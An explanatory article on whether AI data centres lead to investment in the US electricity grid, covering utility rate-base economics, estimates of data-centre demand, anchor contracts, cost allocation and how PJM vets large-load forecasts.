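# Do AI data centres bring about investment in the electricity grid?

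## How the electricity grid is paid for, and what data centres ask of it

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software for remote users. The newest and largest data centres train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and one can draw as much electricity as a city. Some utilities, investors and technology companies in the United States argue that data centres this large will pay for power plants and lines that the country put off building for years. Whether data centres do depends on who may build the plants and lines, who approves them, and how the cost is added to customers' bills.

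### The parts of the grid and who controls them

Power plants, from gas turbines and nuclear reactors to wind and solar farms, generate electricity. Transmission lines carry it at high voltage over long distances to substations, where transformers lower the voltage. Distribution lines then carry it to homes and businesses. A large load, meaning a single customer that draws tens of megawatts or more, often connects directly to the transmission system.

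Power is the rate at which a customer draws electricity, and energy is that rate added up over time. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A customer that drew 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Engineers size plants and lines for the hour of highest demand, called the peak, so the amount of equipment a region needs depends on its peak demand. Energy use determines how much fuel the plants burn and, for most households, the size of the bill.

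In the United States, several bodies share the decisions about which power plants and lines get built. Most customers buy from an investor-owned utility, a private company with a local monopoly. Cities and cooperatives run most other utilities. A state commission sets the investor-owned utility's retail prices and, in many states, must approve new plants or lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, but it does not set retail prices and has no general power to order a plant or line to be built. Regional grid operators run the transmission system and the wholesale market, and plan the larger lines. PJM, the largest, covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. Most of the Southeast and much of the West have no such operator, so utilities there do this work themselves. The main Texas grid, run by an operator called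 ERCOT, is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

Ownership of power plants also varies. In much of the Southeast, the utility owns them and recovers their cost through regulated prices. In Texas and much of PJM's territory, where legislators began splitting up the old monopolies in the 1990s, independent companies own most plants and earn only what they can get from markets and contracts. The wires remain a regulated monopoly almost everywhere.

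### How an asset becomes a charge on bills

For whatever stays under regulation, the regulator sets a revenue requirement, the yearly sum that the utility may collect from its customers:

**Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)**

The rate base is the value of the utility's assets, less the depreciation that customers have already paid. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a line and substations, expects them to last 40 years, and may earn 7.5% a year on the rate base. In the first year customers pay $25 million in depreciation, a fortieth of the cost, and a return of $75 million, for a total of $100 million before taxes and running costs. In the second year the rate base falls to $975 million and the return to about $73 million. Over the 40 years customers repay the $1 billion plus a total return of about $1.54 billion.

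The 7.5% is a weighted average of the interest rate on the utility's debt and the rate of profit that the regulator allows its shareholders. According to Power Magazine's *Investor-Owned Utilities to Spend $1.1T in Grid Boost as Power Demand Spirals*, regulators allowed shareholders a return of 9.73% on average in 2024. A utility that raised half its money from shareholders at that rate and borrowed the rest at about 5.3% would have an average rate of 7.5%.

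Utilities generally recover fuel and wages at cost through the formula, and their profit comes from the last term. A utility can therefore raise its earnings by adding assets, even if it sells no more electricity, provided that the commission accepts the spending as prudent. The assets' long life also creates a risk. If the line in the example served one data centre that closed after ten years, $750 million would still be unpaid. Any part of this that no new customer took on would be what regulators call a stranded cost, and other customers or the shareholders would have to cover it.

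### Was the grid neglected?

Growth in American electricity use slowed in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a study by the consultancy Grid Strategies, gives average growth rates of 8.5% a year in the 1950s, when households were buying new appliances, 2.4% in the 1990s, 0.8% in the 2000s, and 0.2% in the 2010s, when LED bulbs were spreading.

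Estimates of how fast electricity demand has been growing recently depend on the starting year. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) cites federal figures of 0.1% a year for 2005–2019 and 1.7% for 2020–2025, but the second period starts when the pandemic had depressed demand. *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, starts a year earlier and gives 0.8% a year for 2019–2024.

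Utilities kept increasing their spending even when growth in demand slowed. In 2024 investor-owned utilities set a record for capital spending for the thirteenth year running, according to figures from their trade group, the Edison Electric Institute, reported by Power Magazine. The run began in 2012, in the decade with the slowest growth in demand since at least the 1950s. Annual spending rose by about half between 2020 and 2025, from $139.8 billion to a projected $207.9 billion. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, so the real increase was about a fifth. These totals exclude city-owned utilities, cooperatives and the independent companies that built many of the period's gas, wind and solar plants.

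Utilities spent much of the money on transmission and distribution, which they modernised during the 2010s. Generation accounted for only 24% of the total in 2020. By 2025 its share had risen to 30%, or $62.4 billion, compared with $66.5 billion for distribution and $37 billion for transmission. Gas networks and other items made up the rest. In 2024, utilities spent $30 billion on projects to harden the network and make it more resilient.

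Utilities put off work that needed several parties to agree. According to Power Magazine, companies spent decades patching old lines and adding local projects one at a time, while plants, transmission and distribution each followed a separate timetable. Long high-voltage lines fell furthest behind. Wilson and colleagues found that developers completed 322 miles in 2023, when federal planners had indicated a need for about 5,000 miles a year.

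"Long neglected" therefore describes how the money was spent better than how much was spent. Some of what went unbuilt wasn't needed, since extra plants would have stood idle while demand grew at 0.2% a year. Data centres now give utilities a direct reason to add that capacity, but a much weaker reason to replace worn distribution lines in a town without a data centre or to build a regional line that would mostly benefit other areas.

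### How much electricity data centres use

Researchers mostly estimate how much electricity data centres use from the equipment in them, because few official statistics record that use separately. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory count the servers shipped and subtract those past an assumed working life. They multiply the number still running by their average power draw and the hours in a year, then add the electricity used by storage, networks and cooling. In *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*, Huang, Deb and Zareipour (2026) cite the figures for 2018 and 2023 from the laboratory's previous edition. The new edition lowers the 2023 figure, mainly because fewer AI chips had shipped than the laboratory first thought.

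| Year | US data-centre use (TWh) | Share of US electricity | Average draw (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 76 | 1.9% | 9 |
| 2023 | 176, since revised to about 168 | 4.4% before the revision | 19–20 |
| 2024 | 192 | 4.7% | 22 |
| 2025 | about 234 | about 5.5% | 27 |
| 2030 (reference case) | 649 | 11.8% | 74 |

The 2025 figure is based on the model's growth rate of 22% and still partly on projected shipments. Other estimates are higher. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimates 256 TWh, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*, and Canary Media cites a report that gives nearly 313 TWh. Estimates for 2025 thus differ by a third, even though the year is over. Berkeley Lab leaves out cryptocurrency mining, which may explain part of the gap. Its method is also open to inspection, which is a good reason to prefer its estimate.

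Data centres added about 42 TWh to US electricity use in 2025, according to Berkeley Lab's figures. Total US use rose 2.3%, or about 95 TWh, to nearly 4,230 TWh, according to FERC figures reported by Utility Dive. If both figures are right, data centres accounted for a little under half of the increase. This is consistent with a finding by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, that data centres were the largest single contributor to the growth in US demand that year, as reported by Fortune (2026).

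Figures in gigawatts need more care because some describe average draw, some peak draw, and some the size of the installation. Data centres nationwide drew an average of about 27 GW in 2025. Dominion, the main utility in Virginia's data-centre belt, reports that its large data centres average 82% of their peak. At that ratio, the national data-centre peak would be about 33 GW if every site peaked at once. That is less than 4% of the country's total summer peak for 2026, forecast at about 865 GW in the reliability assessment that Utility Dive covered. Yet FERC staff counted more than 50 GW of data-centre capacity in operation at the end of 2025. The difference is mostly spare equipment and half-filled buildings. Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use around 50% of their connection capacity, so their 2030 case needs 148 GW of connections for an average draw of 74 GW.

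EPRI uses lists of projects, rather than chips, to estimate that data centres will use 380–790 TWh in 2030, or 9–17% of US electricity. Its low case includes most sites under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. Its high case includes all the sites in both groups and 30% of those in early planning. *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI* (Scott, 2026) gives the same range as 45–94 GW. These figures are close to average draw, so the peak would be higher.

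Berkeley Lab's estimate of 649 TWh, with a range of 521–843 TWh, is about 50% higher than the roughly 430 TWh that the IEA projected for the United States in 2025 using a similar method. The difference comes from different assumptions about how many AI chips will ship. Because better data is lacking, Berkeley Lab's reference case assumes that owners install all of the world's custom AI chips in the United States. It also does not model shortages of grid power. Both choices raise the estimate.

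The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that global data-centre electricity use will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, when it would be about 3% of all electricity use. This is close to the agency's projection of a year earlier. Investment has grown sharply since then, but so have the queues for chips, turbines and grid connections.

### How much of it is AI

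Most of this electricity is not yet used for AI. EPRI estimates that AI accounts for 15–25% of data-centre use today. The IEA uses the electricity drawn by accelerated servers, which contain specialised chips, as a proxy for AI use. Huang and colleagues report that these servers took about 15% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024. RTO Insider's *EPRI, Epoch AI Estimate Power Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an estimate of 5 GW for American AI in August 2025, roughly a fifth of average US data-centre draw.

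AI's share of data centre electricity use is larger when counted by building. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation, Kauf (2026) projects that electricity use will triple by 2030 at AI-optimised data centres and rise 40% at conventional ones. For the world total to grow from 485 to 950 TWh at those rates, AI-optimised sites must have used roughly a third of the total in 2025.

Nobody can settle the figure from public records. Wilson and colleagues found that no published utility forecast tracks AI load as a category. Operators also disclose little about how heavily they use their servers, and this makes a large difference to forecasts. Smith and colleagues assume that by 2030 servers answering users' requests will run at 20% of their capability on average, and that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. Some industry experts told them that idle draw could reach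 50%. Raising both assumptions to 30% adds 133 TWh to projected US electricity use in 2030, with no extra servers.

AI accounts for a much larger share of the growth in data-centre electricity use than of present use. In the Berkeley reference case, AI servers use about 357 TWh in 2030, or 55% of data-centre electricity. If they used 15–25% in 2024, they account for around 70% of the increase between the two years. Demand from other users is growing too. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres would make up 33% of the growth in US electricity use from 2024 to 2030 if the industry's own forecasts for everyone else hold. Wilson and colleagues estimate that they would make up about 55% of the growth in peak demand that utilities forecast to 2030.

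### How data centres differ from earlier growth

Households added air conditioners and refrigerators one at a time, so a planner who misjudged demand on one street could expect other streets to make up for the error. Demand from a data centre depends on one company's decision. The average size was 25 MW in 2020 and nearly 80 MW for those that opened in 2025, according to a FERC staff report covered by Utility Dive. A single new site can now need 100–1,000 MW, which EPRI equates with 80,000–800,000 homes. A site of that size may need its own substation, new transmission and a share of a new power plant, and if the company cancels, other growth nearby is unlikely to replace the lost demand.

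Data centres also cluster, so their national share of electricity use, about 5%, doesn't show how much they strain the lines in any particular place. They already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI expects 41–59% by 2030, with up to seven other states above 20%. Developers are moving to new states in search of power and land, but they still usually build near cities. Kauf finds that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States lie within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

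A developer can open a data centre in a few years, while power plants, transmission lines and substations often take many. The IEA, which tracks construction by satellite, found that the capacity of cutting-edge AI sites had more than tripled in 18 months. Unless somebody commits money to the grid before a data centre is built, the customer has to wait for power.

Data centres are easier to serve than most customers in one respect, because their demand is steadier. Average demand on the US system is about 60% of its peak, a ratio called the load factor, while Dominion reports 82% for large data centres. One gigawatt of peak demand therefore corresponds to 7.2 TWh of electricity a year at the data centres' load factor, compared with 5.3 TWh at the system's. The same plant and wires earn more as a result, which the IEA compares to an airline route with full aeroplanes. Although demand is steady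 over months, server load in an AI data centre can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, and operators are turning to batteries to smooth it.

Technology companies can also pay more than most customers. The largest of them spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, about twice as much as all American investor-owned utilities combined, and the IEA expects their spending to rise another 75% in 2026. A company with a hall full of expensive chips may lose more from a year's delay than from a high price for power. How much more it would pay is a guess. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026), which models the Texas market, assumes that traditional customers give up electricity altogether at a wholesale price of $70 per megawatt-hour and large data centres at $150. Both prices were chosen for the simulation rather than measured.

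The money from data centres is also not guaranteed for the life of a power line. The IEA notes that data-centre investment has grown beyond what the companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so its pace now depends on what lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn. The line in the worked example takes 40 years to pay off, while Berkeley Lab assumes that an AI server lasts five.

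## How new demand can lead to investment

A data centre brings about investment in the grid only if it leads someone to spend money they would otherwise have kept or spent later. Its owner can encourage this spending by signing a contract that lenders trust, or by paying extra for speed or new technology. Its demand can also increase the sales over which a utility spreads its costs, raise market prices, and give politicians a reason to change the rules. These routes require different conditions and don't all lead to the same equipment being built.

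### Customer equipment, network upgrades and renewal

Some of the money buys equipment that serves only one customer. According to EPRI's *Win-Win Watts* (2026), Meta is paying for an entire 55-acre substation to serve its data centre in Louisiana, at an estimated cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. If Meta left, the substation would be of little use until another large customer took the site.

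Other investment pays for upgrades to the shared grid. Huang and colleagues report that PJM's 2023 plan included $1.2 billion of high-voltage reinforcements, partly for the data centres of northern Virginia. Other customers can use the reinforced network too. A power plant that feeds the grid can also serve other customers, even if one company has contracted for its output.

Renewal means replacing old equipment, much of it local, such as poles, transformers and distribution lines. Utilities would have to do this work even without data centres. According to the American Public Power Association, Berkeley Lab found that spending on wires was a main cause of recent cost increases, and that utilities often spent the money on refurbishing or replacing existing equipment.

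Other customers may help pay for equipment built to serve data centres. E&E News' *Utility customers already subsidizing data center boom* describes a $23 million substation in Virginia that, according to the state regulator's staff, "likely, if not certainly, would not be needed at this time" without data centres. The utility planned to recover the cost through its general transmission rates.

### The anchor argument

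Lenders hesitate to finance a power plant or transmission line that will take years to build if they can't tell who will pay for it. A long contract with a customer removes much of that doubt. Huang and colleagues call data centres that sign such contracts "anchor loads", because the promised revenue lowers the developer's risk and therefore its borrowing costs. In New Mexico, Meta signed a long-term power purchase agreement to buy the output of a 190 MW solar farm with a 50 MW battery, and local regulators and utilities said the commitment helped make the project viable. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas plants with a combined capacity of 2.26 GW, and Meta has guaranteed their revenue for 15 years. Spotlight PA (2026) reports a larger deal in which Meta will help fund seven gas plants and more than 200 miles of transmission lines.

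The contract has to be long enough to recover the cost of the investment. In the earlier example, customers pay off a $1 billion line over 40 years. If a customer committed to the line for only 15 years, $625 million would still be unpaid when the contract ended. The utility could recover the whole cost within those 15 years, but this would raise the first-year charge from $100 million to about $142 million.

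The customer must also be able to pay. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Grid Policy for the AI Demand Surge* (2026) argues that this surge differs from earlier false starts because the world's most creditworthy companies are behind it. That description fits Microsoft or Google. A developer that is still looking for a tenant makes a much weaker promise to pay, unless it posts collateral.

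Even a customer that needs several gigawatts may not be enough to get a transmission line built. Huang and colleagues point out that permits can take years and that many regions plan transmission in formal multi-year cycles, which leave no room for a deal between one customer and a line's owner. Cost-allocation rules, which divide the cost of an investment among customers, can also block a worthwhile project. Where a data centre does anchor investment, its contract supports customer equipment and the plants and network upgrades that serve the site, but gives lenders no reason to finance new poles in distant parts of the state.

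### Spreading fixed costs

A utility must recover the cost of its plants and wires however much electricity it sells. Suppose it sells 25 TWh a year and has yearly fixed costs of $2.0 billion, or $80 per megawatt-hour (MWh). A 500 MW data centre that draws 80% of its peak on average raises yearly sales by 3.5 TWh, to 28.5 TWh. The effect on the fixed cost per MWh depends on how much the utility must spend each year on new plants and wires to serve the data centre.

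| Fixed cost added per year | Total fixed cost | Average per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $2.15 billion | about $75 |
| $280 million (break-even) | $2.28 billion | $80 |
| $500 million | $2.50 billion | about $88 |

The break-even figure is the old average of $80 multiplied by the new sales. At the earlier rate of $100 million a year for each $1 billion of assets, before taxes and running costs, it would support about $2.8 billion of new equipment. According to EPRI, an affiliate of the Indiana utility NIPSCO will invest $7 billion in 3 GW of plants and storage to serve 2.4 GW of Amazon data centres. At that ratio, a 500 MW data centre might need about $1.5 billion of equipment, or roughly $150 million a year. The favourable case is therefore realistic, although taxes, upkeep and extra transmission would raise the yearly cost.

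EPRI expects average prices to fall where the grid has spare capacity, the site is close to existing lines, and the customer can use less power when demand peaks. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) point out in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that new plants can also be cheaper than existing ones, but warn that turbine backlogs, transformer shortages and permitting delays could reverse this advantage. Spare capacity is also running out. EPRI cites a 2024 assessment by NERC, the industry's reliability body, that about half of North American regions could have too little reserve capacity by 2029.

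A lower average cost does not guarantee lower bills for everyone else. If the data centre adds $150 million of cost but negotiates a price under which it pays only $100 million, the other customers must cover $2.05 billion. They then pay $82 per MWh, even though the average cost has fallen to $75. If the data centre adds $500 million of cost and pays all of it, the others still pay $80.

This route produces investment only if somebody spends the surplus. A data centre that pays $80 per MWh brings in $280 million a year, and if it adds only $150 million of cost, $130 million is left over. The state commission can use each dollar of that sum either to cut other customers' bills or to let the utility fund renewal. The full amount would cut those bills by about $5 per MWh or go towards roughly $1.3 billion of renewal. A memo from CloudHQ, a data-centre developer, cites a statement by the Californian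 utility PG&E that each gigawatt of new data-centre demand may save its customers 1–2% on their bills in the long run, because the revenue would help to offset a large capital plan. Of all the routes, this is the most direct way for a data centre to help pay for old local networks.

### Scarcity and high prices

Independent power companies build new plants when they expect electricity prices to stay high enough to recover the cost. Data centres can raise those prices by using up spare supply.

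Crosier and colleagues model this process in Texas, starting with 8 GW of data-centre demand and 55 GW of other demand. In their model, data-centre demand grows by 6 GW a year and other demand by 3%. If nobody builds anything, the average wholesale price rises from $30 to $60 per MWh in ten years. If developers keep building at about the pace of 2015–2025, the price in 2031 averages $33 across 1,000 simulations.

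The model then lets an investor choose how fast to build. The investor builds while supply is short but eventually slows down, even as data centres keep arriving, because each new plant lowers the price that existing plants earn. The model probably exaggerates this slowdown because it treats all the region's plants as one owner's portfolio, whereas a newcomer with no plants would not care about its rivals' losses. It also counts revenue only until 2031, so a plant that opens late has little time to recover its cost.

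High prices also can't shorten the wait for equipment. Crosier and colleagues put the lead time for new gas turbines at five to seven years. They also note that PJM's July 2026 capacity auction attracted only about 525 MW of new resources, when forecast demand had risen by about 2,000 MW.

High wholesale prices may lead companies to build power plants, which other customers can also use. But planners and regulators decide on most transmission lines, so the lines that would make the best use of those plants won't necessarily be built. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models the arrival of 38.9 GW of announced data centres in Texas. In the model, the investment needed is $16.7 billion a year if only plants and storage can expand, and $4.54 billion a year if transmission can expand too.

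### Paying extra for speed or new technology

Some technology companies will pay more than the usual price to get power sooner, or to get a kind of power that nobody yet sells at scale. Google has agreed to support up to 500 MW of small modular reactors from the developer Kairos Power. Meta followed in January 2026 with 20-year nuclear deals, which according to EPRI could support up to 6.6 GW by 2035. The first units of a new design usually cost the most, so an early buyer can help later buyers if the design works and its cost falls.

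Money spent to get power sooner may also do nothing for the shared grid. *The Grid as Platform Infrastructure* (Flegal, 2026) gives the example of xAI, an AI company that rented portable gas generators for its Memphis data centre at a higher cost than grid electricity. Two proposals in Congress would direct such spending to the grid instead. One, described by Latitude Media, would make loads above 150 MW pay for certain upgrades and give them a quicker connection in return. The other, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act*, would let large users voluntarily fund transmission in exchange for service. Either would produce network upgrades. But if the payments bought only a better place in the queue and added no capacity, other customers would wait longer.

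### Political urgency

Data centres also give politicians a reason to change rules that slow construction or determine who pays for it. In January 2026, PYMNTS reported that the White House was planning to propose that PJM hold an auction in which technology companies would bid for new power plants to supply their sites. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, reported that Texas had passed a wide-ranging law on large electricity users, while a stalemate in Virginia had prevented meaningful change.

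The results of this route depend on which rules change. Flegal calls for federal planning of lines between regions and binding deadlines for permit reviews, both of which would help other customers. Senator Tom Cotton's DATA Act would let companies build private plants and networks solely for data centres, outside many of the regulations that apply to the public grid, according to Energy Central's *Cotton proposes allowing data centers to build own power plants, electrical networks*.

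### Why utilities want to build

An investor-owned utility has a reason to welcome data centres because its profit depends on the size of its rate base. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that if regulators allow a higher return than investors require, a utility gains by owning more capital than it needs to serve its customers, an incentive known as the Averch–Johnson effect.

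If shareholders provide half the money for the $1 billion line, and the regulator allows them a 9.73% return when they would have accepted 7.73%, the extra two percentage points on their $500 million are worth $10 million in the first year. If the utility could instead avoid the line by paying customers $5 million a year to use less electricity at the peak, it would generally recover those payments without any profit. Shareholders would therefore be better off if the line were built, even though customers would be better off without it.

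In *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) tested whether utilities invest more when regulators allow them higher returns. They used four decades of American rate cases, the proceedings in which regulators set a utility's prices. They estimate that over the past three decades regulators allowed shareholders one to five percentage points more than the cost of equity. Comparing each utility with itself over time, they found that an extra percentage point led to 3–4% more capital, or 2–4% in another version of the paper. For electric utilities, most of the increase seemed to be in distribution. The excess returns cost consumers about $7 billion a year, most of it extra profit and only a modest part due to the extra equipment.

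Dunkle Werner and Jarvis note that permitting barriers and market power can lead utilities to build too little. A utility can have too many of the assets it can easily build alone, while the region has too few long transmission lines. The Averch–Johnson effect therefore doesn't prove that the grid as a whole is too large.

Data centres strengthen utilities' motive to expand by giving them a justification that regulators may accept. In *Who Pays for Growth?*, Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) linked the arrival of data centres between 2010 and 2024 to utilities' accounts and found that investment and authorised rate bases rose. Watten and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about bills. The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) argues that regulators designed the return on investment to encourage expansion for society as a whole, but that utilities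 are now focusing on a few technology companies.

More spending on transmission does not necessarily produce a better grid. Flegal reports that reliability fixes, the replacement of old equipment and connections for new plants accounted for about 88% of the transmission miles built since 2016. Much of that work was necessary, but projects to relieve congestion made up less than 1% of the miles, and lines between regions received less than 2% of transmission spending from 2016 to 2024. Hale (2026) reports for S&P Global that utilities and transmission companies plan to spend about $138 billion on the grid in 2026–2028. A consumer group calculates that yearly spending at that level would be about twice the average of the previous nine years. If the mix of projects stays the same, most of the increase will go to reliability fixes, replacements and connections for new plants.

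### The case for optimism

*AI is a Positive Catalyst for Grid Growth* (2026), an article in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, states the industry's case. It says that the grid needed one to two trillion dollars of investment in the coming decades even before AI became a large customer, that nobody had found the money, and that companies with trillions to spend now can't operate without the grid. The article calls data centres "the catalyst that makes it impossible to ignore the problem any longer" and argues that a few gigawatts of demand in one region can justify a high-voltage corridor that scattered growth in household demand could not.

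In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), Microsoft promises to ask regulators for rates high enough to cover what its data centres cost the grid, to pay for the lines and substations they need, and to contract for power in advance. It wants technology companies to "pay their own way for the electricity costs they create". In the Midwest, it has contracted for 7.9 GW of new generation, more than double what it uses there. Hale reports that Julien Dumoulin-Smith, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told a transmission trade group that charging grid costs to data centres is "the closest thing to a silver bullet I've seen in a while", but added that the industry hadn't yet worked out how to do it for transmission.

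Flegal, a senior fellow at the Searchlight Institute think tank, wants data centres to help pay for a grid larger than they need. She compares the grid to a road network, which is valuable for everything it makes possible. A line built too early may sit mostly idle for a few years at modest cost, but a shortage can last a decade because lines take that long to build. Large lines also cost less per unit of power carried, since small increases in voltage, height and width can more than double their capacity. She cites a federal estimate that each dollar spent on lines between regions returns $1.60 to $1.80 in benefits. In her view, the richest companies in the economy now have "a direct and urgent stake in fixing and building the grid".

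Her institute proposes an American Grid Infrastructure Fund to make use of that stake. According to Climate Action Now, a campaign group, technology companies could choose to pay into the fund in return for benefits such as faster connection. The fund would pay for repairs to the ageing grid and new transmission.

A company that pays only the costs it causes, as Microsoft offers to do, will fund its own equipment and some network upgrades, but it has no obligation to renew old lines elsewhere. Companies would contribute more than that under the fund, so it depends on them valuing speed highly enough to volunteer. Flegal's best precedent also shows the need for public planning. In 2005 the Texas legislature authorised a set of lines to the state's windy regions. All customers on the state's main grid shared the cost of about $7 billion, and no large customer had to pay first. Wind's share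 of generation rose from 5% to 25% in the following decade.

### Crowding out and bypass

Data centres could also displace projects that would have helped other customers. Wan, Li and Kwon (2026), in *Impact of Data Center Load on Co-Optimized Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning*, searched for the cheapest 15-year plan for a standard test network. Without data centres, the plan was to build one high-voltage line for $85 million. When they added 500 MW of data centres, the cheapest plan included a 400 MW gas plant for $368 million instead of the line. Total cost rose by 62%, mostly because of fuel and other operating costs, and the average wholesale price rose by 45%.

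The gas plant made sense because it relieved the same congested route as the line and also sold power to its neighbours. This result depends on being able to build a plant beside the new demand. In the Texas study, where new gas plants could go only on existing sites, additional lines saved 73% of the investment cost. The result also depends on the plant's price. Wan and colleagues assume about $920 per kilowatt, while NIPSCO's mix of plants and storage comes to about $2,300. At a higher price, the line might have stayed in the plan.

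Data centres can also bypass the grid. According to the University of Houston, utilities increasingly require the largest technology companies to bring their own power or a firm supply contract before connecting them. A company that generates all its own power on site doesn't cost the grid anything to serve, but it also contributes nothing to the grid's fixed costs. In the favourable version of the fixed-cost example, the other customers would lose the $130 million surplus. The option to leave also limits what anyone can charge for shared lines, because a company will pay only up to the point where private power is a better deal, given the wait for each.

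## Estimating how much demand will arrive

Utilities order transformers, lines and power plants years before a data centre opens, so they have to build for forecast demand. If the forecast is too high, customers or investors pay for idle equipment, and if it is too low, the region runs short of power.

### From a request to a line in the forecast

A developer that wants power applies to the local utility, naming a site, a number of megawatts and a date. The utility studies whether its network can carry the load. If the developer goes ahead, the two sign agreements for engineering work, then for construction and service. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) explains that PJM keeps no queue of its own for new customers. PJM learns about them from the utilities.

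PJM's forecast begins with a statistical model whose inputs include the weather, employment, the number of households, industrial output and the efficiency of appliances (Mooney, 2026, *Inputs and Modeling*). For the forecast it published in January 2026, PJM fitted the model to about ten years of data and ran it through 403 weather scenarios (PJM, 2026). The model can forecast demand that follows the economy and the weather, but it can't predict that one company will build a 500 MW data centre campus in a particular county.

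Each July, PJM therefore asks utilities for "large load adjustments", which it adds to the model's result. The utilities file them in September, and PJM vets them during the autumn and publishes the forecast in January. PJM uses the forecast to plan transmission lines and decide how much to buy in its capacity auction, which pays power plants to be available in a future year.

PJM also tries not to count the same growth twice. The utility Duke asked it to adjust its forecast for new factories, but PJM refused because the model's figures for industrial output already covered them (Mooney, 2025, *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*).

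### Why requests exceed demand

A developer that needs one 500 MW site may apply to utilities in three states and choose whichever can connect it soonest. Each utility then records 500 MW, and the national total rises by 1,500 MW. RTO Insider notes that utilities may never supply power to the projects behind most of the requests they hold. Developers have an incentive to apply more than once because a place in the queue costs little and could be worth a great deal if power is scarce. Larger deposits would weaken that incentive.

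Duplicate requests are hard to find because each utility sees only its own applications. For the 2027 forecast, PJM told utilities to ask their large customers whether they had requested the same connection elsewhere. This relies on customers answering honestly. Some cases are also ambiguous, since a developer may pursue three sites and build on two.

Other requests come from developers without a tenant, financing or full control of the land. A site with a promised connection is worth more than one without, so a developer can profit from applying even if it never intends to run a data centre.

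Data centre campuses reach their full size gradually. In *LAS Meeting*, a presentation by the consultancy Charles River Associates, Stover and Patria (2026) used utilities' submissions to study how campuses grow. Larger campuses add more megawatts at a time but take longer to reach full size. In an example where all the campuses start together, small ones could reach full size by 2028, medium-sized ones by 2030 and the largest only in 2036.

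Data centre owners also request more capacity than they use, because they want room for the hottest day, later generations of chips and halls they haven't yet leased. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, found in 2025 that data centres already on its system peaked at about half the capacity they had requested.

Investor-owned utilities have limited reason to correct forecasts that are too high, because high forecasts help justify adding to the rate base. They also have a duty to serve their customers, who are more likely to blame them for a shortage than for a surplus.

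### How PJM vetted requests for its 2026 forecast

Before PJM published the forecast, its chief operating officer, Stu Bresler, said the figure for the year from mid-2027 would be "appreciably lower". According to *PJM to ratchet down projected AI power demand for eastern US* (Behr, 2026), PJM wanted more evidence of how fast developers could build while chips, electronics and specialist construction teams were scarce.

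PJM first sorted projects by evidence of the customer's commitment. It classed a project as firm if the customer had taken on an obligation for electric service or construction, and allowed only firm projects to affect the capacity auction. It classed most others as non-firm, including those with only a feasibility study or a preliminary letter. In most of the zones that make up its territory, PJM counted none of the demand from non-firm projects before 2030 and half of it from then on.

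PJM then assumed that every data centre would take at least 36 months to go from opening to full demand, and that it would draw 70% of its requested capacity unless the utility could show otherwise. PJM accepted a higher figure from the utility AEP, which provided historical data, and 73% from a group of Virginia cooperatives.

The 70% is peak draw as a share of the capacity requested, whereas the load factor is average draw as a share of the peak. With Dominion's load factor of 82%, a data centre that peaks at 70% of its request would draw 57% of it on average, a little above the 50% that Berkeley Lab assumes.

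Suppose that utilities receive requests for 10 GW, all for campuses due to open before 2030.

| Step | Demand remaining |
|---|---|
| Requests filed | 10 GW |
| After removing duplicates | 6 GW |
| With signed agreements | 3 GW |
| At 70% utilisation | 2.1 GW |

If demand rose evenly over 36 months, the forecast would include 0.7 GW a year after opening and 1.4 GW after two years. The 3 GW without signed agreements would add nothing before 2030. From 2030, they could add 1.05 GW (3 GW at 70% utilisation, then halved), bringing the total to 3.15 GW.

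Removing duplicates makes the largest cut in the example, although PJM has the least evidence for that step. Missed duplicates should have little effect on the near-term figure, because few developers will sign binding agreements for three sites when they need one. If the 3 GW of signed projects are all distinct, the result is 2.1 GW however many duplicates the original list contained. Missed duplicates inflate the forecast mainly after 2030, when PJM begins to count projects without commitments.

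The test of commitment is also weaker when the penalty for withdrawing is small. Maryland's consumer advocate, Lapp (2025), urged PJM's board to make its review criteria fully transparent, arguing that billions of dollars in costs depended on the forecast.

Finally, PJM compared the total with national projections from consultancies, the research firm BNEF and the press. It estimated that its territory held about 40% of US data centres in 2025, and concluded that national growth could support up to about 30 GW of new data-centre demand there by 2030. The non-firm requests far exceeded that, so PJM scaled them down further.

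That ceiling looks too high. In Berkeley Lab's reference case, the average draw of US data centres rises from 27 GW in 2025 to 74 GW in 2030. At a load factor of 82%, their peak demand would grow by about 57 GW, and a 40% share for PJM would be 23 GW. PJM would need to attract more than half of the national growth to reach 30 GW. Mooney notes that the large volume of firm projects may indicate that PJM's share is rising, but Charles River Associates puts the present share lower, at 35%.

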